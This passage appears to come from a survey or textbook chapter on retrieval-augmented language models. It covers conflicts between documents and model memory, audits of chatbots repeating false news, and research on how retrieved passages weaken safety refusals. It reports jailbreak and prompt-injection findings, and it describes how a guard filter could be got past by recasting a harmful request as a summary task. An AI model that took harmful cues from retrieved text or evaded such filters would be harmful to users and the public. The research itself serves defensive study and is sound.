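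What it should do depends on how reliable each source is. Let $d$ be the chance that the document gives the right figure and $m$ the chance that the model's memory does, and assume that errors in one are unrelated to errors in the other. If the two disagree and one of them is right, the chance that the document is the right one is

$$\frac{d(1 - m)}{d(1 - m) + m(1 - d)}$$

which is above one half whenever $d$ is larger than $m$. For a leaflet that is right 99% of the time and a memory that is right 90% of the time, it is 92%. For a web page about a fresh rumour that is right 70% of the time, it is 21%, and the same model should keep its own answer. The difficulty is in estimating the two numbers. The model's confidence in "40" is a poor guide to $m$, because its training could not have included a change that came later. The date on the leaflet is a better clue.

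### Altering a fact in the passage

To create a conflict on purpose, researchers take a passage that answers a question, change the answer in it, and see which answer the model gives. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, wrote software to do this automatically. In one example, they changed a passage about the First World War to state that the United States had declared war on Taiwan, and the model still answered "Germany". They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. If $p_o$ is the share of answers that match the original and $p_s$ the share that match the substitute, their memorisation ratio is

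$$M = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

The models were versions of Google's T5, fine-tuned to answer questions from a passage. They seldom gave the substitute answer in more than half of cases. Some answers were neither the original nor the substitute, so the conflict also made the models less stable. Larger models were more likely to keep the original answer. On questions like those in the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion weights.

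Part of the cause lay in the fine-tuning. Models trained with a worse retriever ignored the passage more often, presumably because so many of their training passages were useless that memory was more reliable. Longpre and colleagues therefore added altered passages to the training data, with the altered answer marked as correct. On questions from the training set, the memorisation ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on unaltered questions whose answers had not appeared in training rose from 32.9% to 40.0%. An assistant trained this way would readily use the new pelmirol limit, but it would probably use a misprint just as readily, since the training rewards it for giving altered answers such as "Taiwan".

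### Drug doses with altered figures

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested both versions of the dose question. Their 1,294 questions cover six subjects, and 249 of them are about drug doses, taken from a reference site for clinicians. The researchers asked each question without a document, then with the relevant page, and then with altered copies of the page. For doses, they multiplied the correct figure by factors from 0.1 to 10. The table covers the cases in which either the model's own answer or the document was right, but not both:

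| Model | Followed a false document over its own right answer | Followed a correct document over its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

Three years after Longpre found models sticking to their training when documents contradicted it, the main fault was accepting false documents. A greater willingness to accept corrections did not fully explain this, since Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct documents equally often, but Opus accepted about half as many false ones.

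The size of an alteration was one clue that helped the models reject it. When Wu and colleagues asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory; the correct figure was 30 mg. It kept its answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but changed it when the document gave either the correct 30 mg or an incorrect 45 mg. Models are therefore more likely to catch a misplaced decimal point than a plausible misprint.

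Models were also less likely to follow the document when they were more confident in their own answer. Each additional 10 percentage points of probability they gave that answer reduced the likelihood by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Wu and colleagues used this in a correction that measures the model's confidence with and without the document, each relative to its usual level, and keeps the answer with the higher relative confidence. The correction raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. Errors from following a false document fell from 30.4% of cases to 10.7%, but errors from ignoring a correct one rose from 2.1% to 8.5%, which would make the correction a bad choice for pelmirol.

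The benchmark gives equal weight to conflicts in which the document is right and conflicts in which the model is right. In a well-kept store, the document will be right far more often. The next table applies the measured rates to other mixtures, and compares them with a program that simply copies the document's figure:

| Share of conflicts in which the document is right | GPT-4o | Claude Opus | Always copy the document |
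|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61.5% | 74.3% | 50% |
| 90% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 90% |
| 99% | 89.7% | 89.8% | 99% |

When more than about 86% of the documents are correct, copying them gives more accurate answers than either model does. A pharmacy that gets its leaflets from the regulator should therefore tell its assistant to follow them, and have a person check them for misprints. An assistant that searches the open web needs to use more judgement. In tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4 followed documents more often when told to adhere strictly to them than when invited to use its own judgement.

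### Newer models and messier conflicts

The models in ClashEval are now more than two years old. When Walters and colleagues gave three newer models a correct page, two of them almost never kept to the outdated claim. That is a much better result than Longpre's, but the test covered only cases where the document was right, so a model that followed every document would have scored perfectly.

*CC-VQA* (2026) reports that, in a test of questions about images, adding retrieved articles raised accuracy by 16.82% but introduced errors in 10.53% of the cases that the model had answered correctly by itself. One reason for the errors is that the retriever can fetch an article about something that looks similar to the subject of the image. The article may be true but not apply to the question, like a leaflet for adults retrieved when a customer asks about a child.

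Documents can also contradict one another. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of conflict and cites earlier work showing that real Wikipedia passages can support incompatible answers. For *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), human annotators read the top ten Google results for each question and labelled the kind of disagreement, if any. The kind matters because a model should give the newer figure when a page is outdated, but report both views when opinions differ. The researchers found that Google's short excerpts often left out the context needed to resolve the conflict. A pharmacy's software could cause the same problem if it splits leaflets into passages without keeping the date.

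### Chatbots and false news

Chatbots that search the web for news retrieve false documents in ordinary use, not only in experiments where researchers alter the text. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests the leading chatbots on false claims in circulation. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated such claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

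In NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts choose ten false claims and put each to every chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. An answer that repeats the claim counts as false even if it urges caution. Each chatbot gets only 30 prompts, so the results for individual products are rough. Euronews (2025) reports rates of 10% for Claude, 17% for Gemini, 40% for ChatGPT and 57% for Inflection's Pi, which correspond to 3, 5, 12 and 17 answers. The gap between Claude and Pi is too large to be due to chance, but Claude and Gemini differ by only two answers.

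The same audit shows an improvement if declining to answer counts as a failure. By that measure, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%, according to NewsGuard's *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (2025), so correct rebuttals rose from 51% to 65%. If the only change was in the 31% of questions that chatbots used to decline, 17 points of that 31 became false answers and 14 became correct ones. That result may be acceptable for celebrity gossip, but it would be a poor one for drug doses.

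"Nearly doubled" also depends on the months compared. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* gives the results of the first audit, in 2024, when 90 of 300 answers were false. In June 2025, NewsGuard counted 94 false answers out of 330. The table adds July 2025, from NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), and January 2026, from NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which gives only the rate of false answers:

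| Audit | Repeated the claim | Did not answer | Rebutted the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audit, 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | Just over 28% | | |

The fall in unanswered questions is clear. The rate of false answers varies between audits, partly because each one uses new claims, and the January 2026 rate is similar to the first.

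NewsGuard blames web search for the rise, since chatbots now draw on unreliable sites instead of citing their training cutoff. This is plausible, but the audits don't isolate the effect of search. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that companies had also changed their chatbots to decline less often, and that both changes made some answers more accurate. Asking the same chatbot the same questions with search on and off would separate the two effects.

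#### The critics

The most detailed criticism concerns an earlier NewsGuard report, from March 2025, which found that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers. The report suggested that the network was deliberately targeting the chatbots. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts or its grading rules, and that it had used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots from two cities, repeating each prompt four times in each city. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim. The University of Technology Sydney's website (UTS, 2025) describes a smaller check in which ChatGPT and Copilot correctly dismissed two of the false claims NewsGuard had tested.

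NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* replies that real users do ask leading questions and that some want propaganda. It adds that later tests are easier because by then the chatbots can find articles that debunk the claim. Full Fact (2026) offers some support for the second point. It recorded 39 major chatbot errors over five months, and after it published a fact check, some of the chatbots corrected their answers while others kept repeating the falsehood.

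Both sides may be right about different questions. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, 34 answers cited the Pravda network, nearly all in response to narrow prompts about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers call such a gap a data void. A chatbot that searches in a data void finds only the false version, so even a good retriever returns it, and the user gets the same bad answer whether or not anyone planned it. Questions about breaking news often fall into such gaps, but ordinary questions seldom do, which may be why the 5% figure is so much lower than NewsGuard's.

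#### Results from 2026

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) reports the fullest recent test. In July, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The chatbots rebutted the story about three quarters of the time. They also failed less often than web search, which NPR counted as failing if all the relevant links on the first page of results repeated the falsehood.

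This looks better than the 65% of August 2025, but NPR's test was easier because it included no requests to help spread a falsehood and some of the stories had been around for months. However, NPR counted muddled answers as failures. Meta AI, for example, wrongly attributed an invented story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine and included doubts only in the sixth paragraph. Google objected that the questions were unlike normal use and that many "failed" answers gave useful context.

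NPR also found that sites aligned with the foreign governments appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed than where it succeeded, which suggests that the documents mattered. This is only a correlation, and a story with few good sources is harder to check in any case.

In September 2026 NewsGuard looked at sources instead of false claims. *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that 48.2% of 168 answers about American elections cited at least one site that looks like a local newspaper but has political backers. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. The statements in those answers may well have been true, but a reader could not have known to check them. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in findings like these, because it sells source ratings and now also offers its own AI answer service. That is a reason to want the prompts published,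 though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

### Limiting the damage

People can also plant text in a document store or on the web to steer a model's answers, and Ni and colleagues list this among the new risks of retrieval. Most measures against planted text also help with unintentional errors.

The simplest measure is to control what goes into the document store. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study that tested chatbots on claims already checked by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. It concludes that a curated database of evidence is currently the most promising aid to automated fact-checking. But most of the claims were old, and a curated database can't help with a claim that nobody has checked yet. This hardly matters for a pharmacy, since the regulator publishes the new limit before any customer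 asks about it. The pharmacy should also restrict who can add or edit leaflets, because its assistant will repeat whatever they contain.

On the open web, the system can rank pages by reliability as well as relevance, since a false story about the exact question asked is highly relevant. Ranking by reliability raises $d$ in the formula above. Keeping the publisher and date attached to each passage also helps, because the model can then take them into account. In NPR's test, ChatGPT noticed that the figures for a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media. The election audit suggests that chatbots rarely tell readers this kind of information about their sources.

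Several passages are safer than one if they are independent. If three leaflets each have a 5% chance of a misprint, unrelated to one another, the chance that at least two are wrong is

$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.7\%$$

If all three copy the same source, it is still 5%. Counting web pages is therefore a weak test of truth, because a hundred sites can repeat a false story from a single source.

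Even with genuinely different passages, a model may not weigh them well. Wu and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with four similar documents added to the original one:

| Model | Followed the false document, alone | With four others | Followed the correct document, alone | With four others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.2% | 38.3% | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| Claude Opus | 28.7% | 23.7% | 90.1% | 77.8% |

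GPT-4o became much more resistant to falsehood and lost little in return. Claude Opus lost more than it gained, at least if both kinds of conflict are equally common. Its accuracy on drug questions with a correct page fell from 82.7% to 71.9%. Wu and colleagues mention that it might help to have the model answer from each passage separately and then combine the answers, so that a bad passage can't affect how the model reads the others.

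The last measure deals with prompt injections, which are instructions to the assistant embedded in a passage. The model may obey them because the passage and the operator's instructions are both just tokens in the context. Developers respond by training models on examples in which the right answer uses the facts in a document but ignores any orders. This is compatible with Longpre's training, which taught models to accept what a passage states, since a model can accept a leaflet's facts without following its instructions. It doesn't protect against the misprint, though. "The maximum daily dose is 45 mg" is not an order, so a model that treats fetched text strictly as information can still repeat it to a customer.

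## Retrieval and harmful content

Retrieving an up-to-date leaflet can help a pharmacy's AI assistant correct a wrong dose, but it won't stop the assistant from explaining how to forge a prescription. Some developers use retrieval to prevent harmful output, but they store examples of harmful text or written rules instead of facts. Several studies of ordinary systems, which retrieve facts, have found that the retrieved documents can make a model more likely to answer harmful requests, even when the documents themselves are harmless.

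### A store of text to avoid

Nearest-neighbour language models mix a model's own next-token probabilities with probabilities from stored text. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *Goodtriever*, adapted the idea to reduce toxic language, such as insults and threats. They built one store from online comments that at least half of the human labellers had marked as toxic, and another from comments that no labeller had marked. For each token, the two stores supply two distributions, which the system combines with the model's own:

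$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \propto p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \left(\frac{p_{\text{clean}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{p_{\text{toxic}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose the model is about to finish "My neighbour is a complete" and gives an insult a probability of 0.40 and "stranger" 0.60. The clean store gives them 0.10 and 0.90, and the toxic store gives each 0.50. With α at 2, the setting in *From One to Many* (2024), a multilingual follow-up, the insult's share becomes

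$$\frac{0.40 \times 0.2^2}{0.40 \times 0.2^2 + 0.60 \times 1.8^2} \approx 0.8\%$$

With α at 0.5 it would be about 18%. The formula has the same form as the optimal policy in reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty, where the log ratio of the two stores' probabilities corresponds to the reward and α corresponds to 1/β. Goodtriever therefore adjusts the probability of each token much as fine-tuning would adjust the probabilities of whole replies, but without changing the model's weights.

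The researchers gave the models 10,000 harmless openings and had them write 25 short continuations of each. With the largest GPT-2 model they tested, the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 25% to 4%, and the text was almost as fluent as before. The share fell by the same amount for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. For an OPT model of similar size it fell only to 16%, from 39%, perhaps partly because the researchers had to lower α to 0.5 to get satisfactory text. Writing took 77% longer than with GPT-2 alone, compared with 212% longer for an older, slightly more effective method that runs two extra fine-tuned models alongside the first.

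A developer can also add new kinds of abuse to the toxic store without any training. When Pozzobon and colleagues added comments about five demographic groups, one group at a time, the results were close to those of the older method retrained on all the data at every step. The stores don't have to be large. Cutting the toxic one from 9.4 million tokens to 640,000 and the clean one from 41.7 million to 857,000 did not change the average worst-case toxicity.

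A store of clean text seems to reduce toxicity much less when it isn't paired with a store of toxic text. In *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) rebuilt RETRO, a type of model that learns to use retrieved text during pretraining. When it retrieved from its own training corpus, its output was more toxic than that of an ordinary model trained on the same data. When it retrieved from Wikipedia, the probability of toxic output was 35%, compared with 37% for the ordinary model. Wikipedia articles give the model examples of polite writing, but they don't directly lower the probability of an insult. Goodtriever's results are consistent with this, since a version with only the toxic store also reached 4%, though its text was less fluent.

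None of this would do much to stop a model from explaining how to forge a prescription. Such instructions can consist entirely of polite, ordinary words, and the classifier used in these experiments would probably give them a low toxicity score. The method is also easy to reverse. Pozzobon and colleagues acknowledge that swapping the two stores produces a system that prefers toxic text.

### Labelled examples and written rules

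Retrieval can also help a separate filter detect harmful requests. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a filter from Meta. Its library holds about 3,500 safe requests and 3,600 unsafe ones, each with a label and a short explanation. When a new request arrives, the system retrieves the two most similar requests of each kind. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters takes these and the new request as input, and the probability it assigns to the token "unsafe" is the score. If people find a new way around the filter, the developer can add examples of it to the library, which take effect within minutes or hours, whereas retraining a filter usually takes days or weeks.

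On an unfamiliar set of image prompts, the filter's area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.229, where 1 means that it scores every unsafe request above every safe one. Adding 1,691 examples to the library raised this to 0.791 with the same weights. The new examples came from the same datasets as the test prompts, so this is much stronger evidence that the filter can be updated quickly for a known problem than that it can detect new kinds of unsafe requests.

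Chen and colleagues reversed all the labels in the library and removed the explanations to test how closely the filter follows it. The filter then flagged 99.5% of the safe requests it had passed before, but passed only 12.3% of the unsafe ones it had flagged. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 3's existing safety training. A pharmacy could therefore use such a library to ban a topic quickly, but would have trouble permitting one, such as nurses' questions about lethal doses.

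A written rule covers more cases than an example. Llama Guard reads its whole policy from the context, but a guard can also retrieve only the rules it needs. The guard in *RePolicy* (2026) judges the actions of AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. It chooses a policy from a library, and the system adds the full text of that policy to the context. The guard then gives its reasons and a verdict. The training libraries include unrelated policies and decoys so that the guard has to learn to choose, and reinforcement learning rewards both the choice and the verdict.

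Retrieving the right rule achieves little if the guard model doesn't use it. *LPG* (2026) describes a test that deletes only the rule an unsafe case breaks, so that the correct verdict becomes "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model, did so in only 36%, so it was apparently judging mostly by what it had learned in training. With all the rules deleted, the models labelled almost everything safe, so a search that returned no rules could let a harmful request through.

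*AdaGuard* (2026) addresses this in the training data. Some of its examples keep the interaction the same and change a permission, threshold or exception in the policy. Others keep the policy the same and change a fact, such as whether the user had authorisation. A guard can't classify both versions correctly without reading the policy and the record of the interaction.

### Safe models with safe documents

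Most retrieval systems hold ordinary documents, but a model that refuses harmful requests may still give harmful answers when it is supplied with them. A model that refuses to explain forgery may still have the knowledge in its weights, so it could give an explanation that none of the documents contain. Developers often measure refusals with no documents in the context, and those measurements don't show whether the model will keep refusing once documents are added.

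An and colleagues tested this with eleven models and 5,592 harmful questions from nine datasets, covering 16 kinds of risk from malware to unlicensed legal advice. For each question, BM25 retrieved five paragraphs from the 20 million in English Wikipedia. The models answered first without the paragraphs, then with an instruction to use only the paragraphs, and then with permission to add their own knowledge. Llama Guard 2 judged the answers, and the results for the two conditions with paragraphs were nearly the same.

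The researchers also had two models check the paragraphs for harmful content. They counted a set of five as unsafe if both models flagged the same paragraph in it, which happened for 5.3% of questions. The table gives the share of unsafe answers from each model, with the retrieved sets split into safe and unsafe ones:

| Model | No documents | Safe passages | Unsafe passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
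| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B, version 0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Mistral-7B, version 0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

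Llama-3-8B's overall rate with retrieval is the average of its two rates, weighted by how often each kind of set turned up:

$$0.947 \times 7.9\% + 0.053 \times 31.5\% \approx 9.2\%$$

The rate was 0.3% without documents. A perfect filter that replaced every unsafe set of documents with a safe one would have lowered the rate with documents only from 9.2% to about 7.9%, so harmful passages explain little of the increase. They may explain even less than the table suggests, because most of the unsafe sets concerned malware, and the models may answer malware questions more readily whatever the passages contain.

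Retrieval also widened the range of failures. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in 7 of the 16 risk categories without documents and in all 16 with them. The effect isn't inevitable, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers barely changed and was about 1% overall with retrieval. Zephyr was not very safe even without retrieval, because its developers had made it from a Mistral model without keeping the safety training.

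Gemma's low rate is misleading because the model is poor at finding information in the passages, including dangerous information. On harmless questions whose answers were in the passages, it answered only 42.5% correctly and declined to answer 22.2%, often because it wrongly concluded that the passages contained nothing relevant.

The absolute rates depend on a single automated judge and a strict policy. An and colleagues point out that using a collection of statutes to answer a legal question might be acceptable, although their policy forbids unlicensed legal advice. The rise from 0.3% to 7.9% is more reliable than either figure because the same judge applied the same policy to both.

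### Why harmless passages might matter

An and colleagues read a sample of unsafe answers based on safe passages and found that models sometimes used harmless facts for harmful purposes. One passage explained why some people deny climate change and how to respond to them. The model used it to write a misleading speech denying climate change. A filter that removes only harmful passages would leave that one in.

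In other answers, the model added harmful details from its own knowledge, despite the instruction to use only the passages. To measure how often models ignore that instruction, An and colleagues asked harmless questions and supplied five random passages with each. A model that relied entirely on the passages should answer almost none of the questions correctly. Phi-3-Medium got 28.8% right and Llama-2-70B 21.1%, but Llama-3-8B got only 0.3%, so a general tendency to answer from memory can't explain Llama-3-8B's increase. An and colleagues suspect that relevant passages make a model more likely to treat a topic as acceptable, and that once it starts to answer, it also draws on its own knowledge. A model trained without the harmful knowledge, like the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, couldn't add it.

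Safety training may also be part of the cause. Its examples usually consist of a request and a refusal, whereas a retrieval system asks the model to summarise several passages. If that task leads the model to open with "According to the documents" instead of "I cannot", shallow alignment would do little to prevent harmful content after that opening. This explanation fits the results, but An and colleagues did not look inside the models to check it.

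Retrieval made Llama-3-8B less safe against plain harmful questions but harder to attack with two programs that An and colleagues tested. The programs search for text that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. Most of the texts that worked without documents failed once documents were present. Repeating the search with documents in the context worked better, but the added text also changed which passages the retriever returned, so many of these attacks failed too.

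### With and without the answer

Because a real retriever chose the passages in An and colleagues' experiment, the researchers could not control how relevant they were or how much of the answer they gave away. RAG-Safety-Bench separates these factors. Each model answers the same 346 questions without documents, with a set that includes the answer, with passages on the same topic that lack it, and with random passages on harmless subjects. The table shows how often each model gave the correct answer to a harmful question:

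| Model | No documents | Answer included | Related passages | Random passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured harmfulness separately with three safety judges and found a similar pattern. All five models gave the most harmful answers when a passage contained the answer and the fewest with random passages. With related passages, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as harmful as without documents, or less so. Phi was slightly more harmful, though its rate was still very low, and Qwen was clearly more harmful. In one case, Qwen's output included a remark that the passages did not contain the information, followed by dangerous instructions.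 With random passages, the output ended after the same remark. Qwen's rate of correct answers rose by only 1.4 percentage points with related passages, so some of the extra harmful text may have been wrong.

These results support An and colleagues' most practical point, that a low rate of harmful answers without documents does not guarantee a low rate with them. Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents, but the least safe when given related passages or the answer. The results also confirm that harmless passages can bring out harmful knowledge from a model's weights, though the effect was clear in one model and slight in another. An and colleagues found that safe passages increased harmful answers in nine of their eleven models.

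The choice of questions may explain much of the difference. The questions in RAG-Safety-Bench are about facts that appear in particular Wikipedia articles, and a model that hasn't learned the fact can add little to a related passage. The benchmark leaves out legal and financial advice, two of the areas in which Llama-3-8B was already weakest without documents. It also leaves out requests to write harmful material, such as the speech about climate change, for which almost any relevant passage provides usable material.

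The random passages help to rule out long context alone as the cause of weaker refusals, because they made all five models safer. Part of that safety came from a lack of relevant information. Indira Saravanan and Fraser sorted the models' refusals by reason and found that more of them cited missing information when the passages were less relevant. Many of these replies were therefore abstentions, and an assistant that declines to explain forgery only because its leaflets don't cover it may well explain it once somebody adds a police training manual to the document store.

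All five models answered at least 82% of harmless questions correctly when a passage held the answer, so poor reading skills can't explain the results this time. The models that did best on the harmless questions tended to give fewer correct answers to the harmful ones (a correlation of −0.70), but with only five models, that could easily be chance.

### Assistants that search

An assistant that decides when to search gets extra instructions as well as retrieved text. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave five small models access to Wikipedia or the open web. Without retrieval, the models refused 95% to 98% of the harmful questions from XSTest. They refused 68% to 86% with Wikipedia and 55% to 89% with one of the web-search systems. On questions about stereotypes, some of the models with retrieval refused less often than copies of the same models that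 had been altered to stop refusing.

A single retrieved document was enough to produce most of the loss of safety in a Llama model. Retrieving more documents made the model only slightly less safe, and better search made no clear difference, although it raised the share of needed documents found from 17% to 50%. On harmless questions, safety scores hardly changed. Yu and colleagues conclude that the loss of safety is largely independent of the retrieved content. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion, because they varied the number of documents and the accuracy of the search but never deliberately supplied irrelevant text. The instructions to search and summarise could also have weakened refusals on their own.

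Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, compared models that could choose whether to search with models whose software always added passages. The table shows the share of harmful answers to 313 direct harmful requests:

| Model | No retrieval | Model may search | Passages always added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 31.3% | 52.7% | 70.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.3% | 27.3% | 51.0% |
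| Qwen-2.5-14B | 8.8% | 7.9% | 17.3% |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B | 1.9% | 11.2% | 11.4% |

Searching on every question about a dose protects the pharmacy's customers from outdated figures, but also searching when someone asks about forgery may make a harmful answer more likely. The software could limit automatic searches to questions about doses.

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) give the clearest evidence that the relevance of retrieved pages matters. They matched 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and rated each page from 1 (argues against the harmful act) to 5 (helps with it). GPT-4o then scored the answers of eight open models from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score was 1.80 without a page and 1.72 with pages on unrelated topics. It rose to 2.91 with pages that helped with the act, and to 2.25 even with pages that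 argued against it.

The harmful details in these answers were often missing from the page, so they probably came from the models' weights. When the researchers hid the words specific to the harmful subject, the models refused again, even though the page still contained arguments against the act. This is consistent with An and colleagues' suggestion that relevant text prompts models to recall information they would otherwise withhold.

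Timing had an effect of its own. The models were more harmful when they fetched a page in response to the harmful request than when they had fetched the same page one turn earlier, in response to a harmless one. Nawal and colleagues describe the total increase in the harm score as a sum:

$$\Delta H = \alpha + \beta B + \gamma s$$

Here $B$ is 1 if the model fetches the page for the harmful request and 0 if it fetched the page earlier, and $s$ ranges from 0 for a page that argues against the act to 1 for a page that helps with it. The averages give about 0.22 for β and 0.66 for γ, which leaves about 0.23 for α, the effect of having any relevant page. The researchers suggest that a model becomes less likely to refuse a request once it has acted on it by fetching a page.

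The effects were much smaller in most of the commercial models. Pages that argued against the harmful act raised the score by 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model, and by 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of these experiments includes a frontier model released in 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results suggest that better safety training can largely prevent the problem, but a pharmacy that uses a new model would still have to test it with leaflets in its context.

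### Training, filtering and checking

If safety training fails because it never included documents, the obvious remedy is to include them. Zhan and colleagues trained two Qwen models by reinforcement learning on a mixture of ordinary questions and harmful requests, with a search tool available throughout. For an ordinary question, the model earned a reward for a correct answer. For a harmful request, leaving aside scaling and formatting, the reward was

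$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + 0.01 \sum_{t} 0.9^{\,t-1} v_t$$

A safe answer earned between 1 and 4 points for helpfulness, and an unsafe one lost 1.5. For each search, $v_t$ was 1 if the query was safe and −3.5 if it was not. The table compares the resulting 7-billion-weight model with one trained only to answer questions, and with simple filters added to that model. It gives the share of harmful answers on three sets of requests:

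| Remedy | Mixed harmful requests | Direct harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% |
| Skip unsafe searches | 30.5% | 31.1% | 84.7% |
| Remove unsafe documents | 31.7% | 35.2% | 85.7% |
| Safety training with search | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% |

The trained model answered ordinary questions as accurately as before. The small reward for safe queries seems to have mattered, because without it the rates were 8.9%, 5.8% and 3.6%. The smaller model improved less and still gave harmful answers to 48.9% of jailbreaks.

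These are large gains, but the training also taught the model to search less. It searched on 68.6% of the direct harmful requests before training and only 4.9% afterwards. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave if software put passages in its context whether or not it searched. The same automated judge provided the training rewards and scored the test, which may make the method look better than it is. Zhan and colleagues did not test harmless requests that sound harmful, so over-refusal could have increased without affecting the accuracy scores.

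Adding a safety prompt takes fewer resources than training a model. Yu and colleagues used a prompt that instructed models to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check their answers afterwards. With web search, the prompt raised Gemma's refusal rate on the XSTest questions from 78% to 93%, but it did not improve the results for the Llama and Mistral models.

Filtering passages did little in Zhan and colleagues' experiment, and Nawal and colleagues found why it is so difficult. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 39.4% of the pages that directly helped with a harmful act. It also flagged 18.8% of the pages that argued against one, and removing those would deprive readers of useful warnings. Shortening the pages didn't solve the problem either. Compared with no retrieval, summaries still raised the average harm score by 0.58, and using only the most relevant excerpts raised it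 by 0.88, about as much as full pages did in the main experiment. BM25 had chosen those excerpts using the harmful request itself, so they were probably the parts most likely to lead to harmful output.

Llama Guard 3 did better when it checked the request and the page together, catching 86.1% of the harmful pairs and flagging none of 488 harmless ones. But when the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral one to summarise the page, it caught only 35.0%, so it was relying mostly on the wording of the request. A forger who asks the assistant to summarise a page about prescription security might get past it.

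A check on the finished answer can catch harmful text whether it came from a page or from the weights. After Llama Guard 3 had filtered the answers, 5.1% of responses were still harmful with retrieval, compared with 3.6% without. The filter also wrongly flagged 21% to 25% of acceptable responses, though this rate would probably be lower for everyday questions to a pharmacy, since every request in this test was harmful. With the same filter, fetching the page one turn before the harmful request cut the gap between answers with and without retrieval from 1.5 percentage points to 0.7. This order is possible when a user opens a document before asking about it, but a pharmacy usually can't choose the leaflet until it has read the question. One commercial model, DeepSeek-V3, was more harmful when it had fetched the page first.

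## Choosing between fine-tuning and retrieval, and combining them

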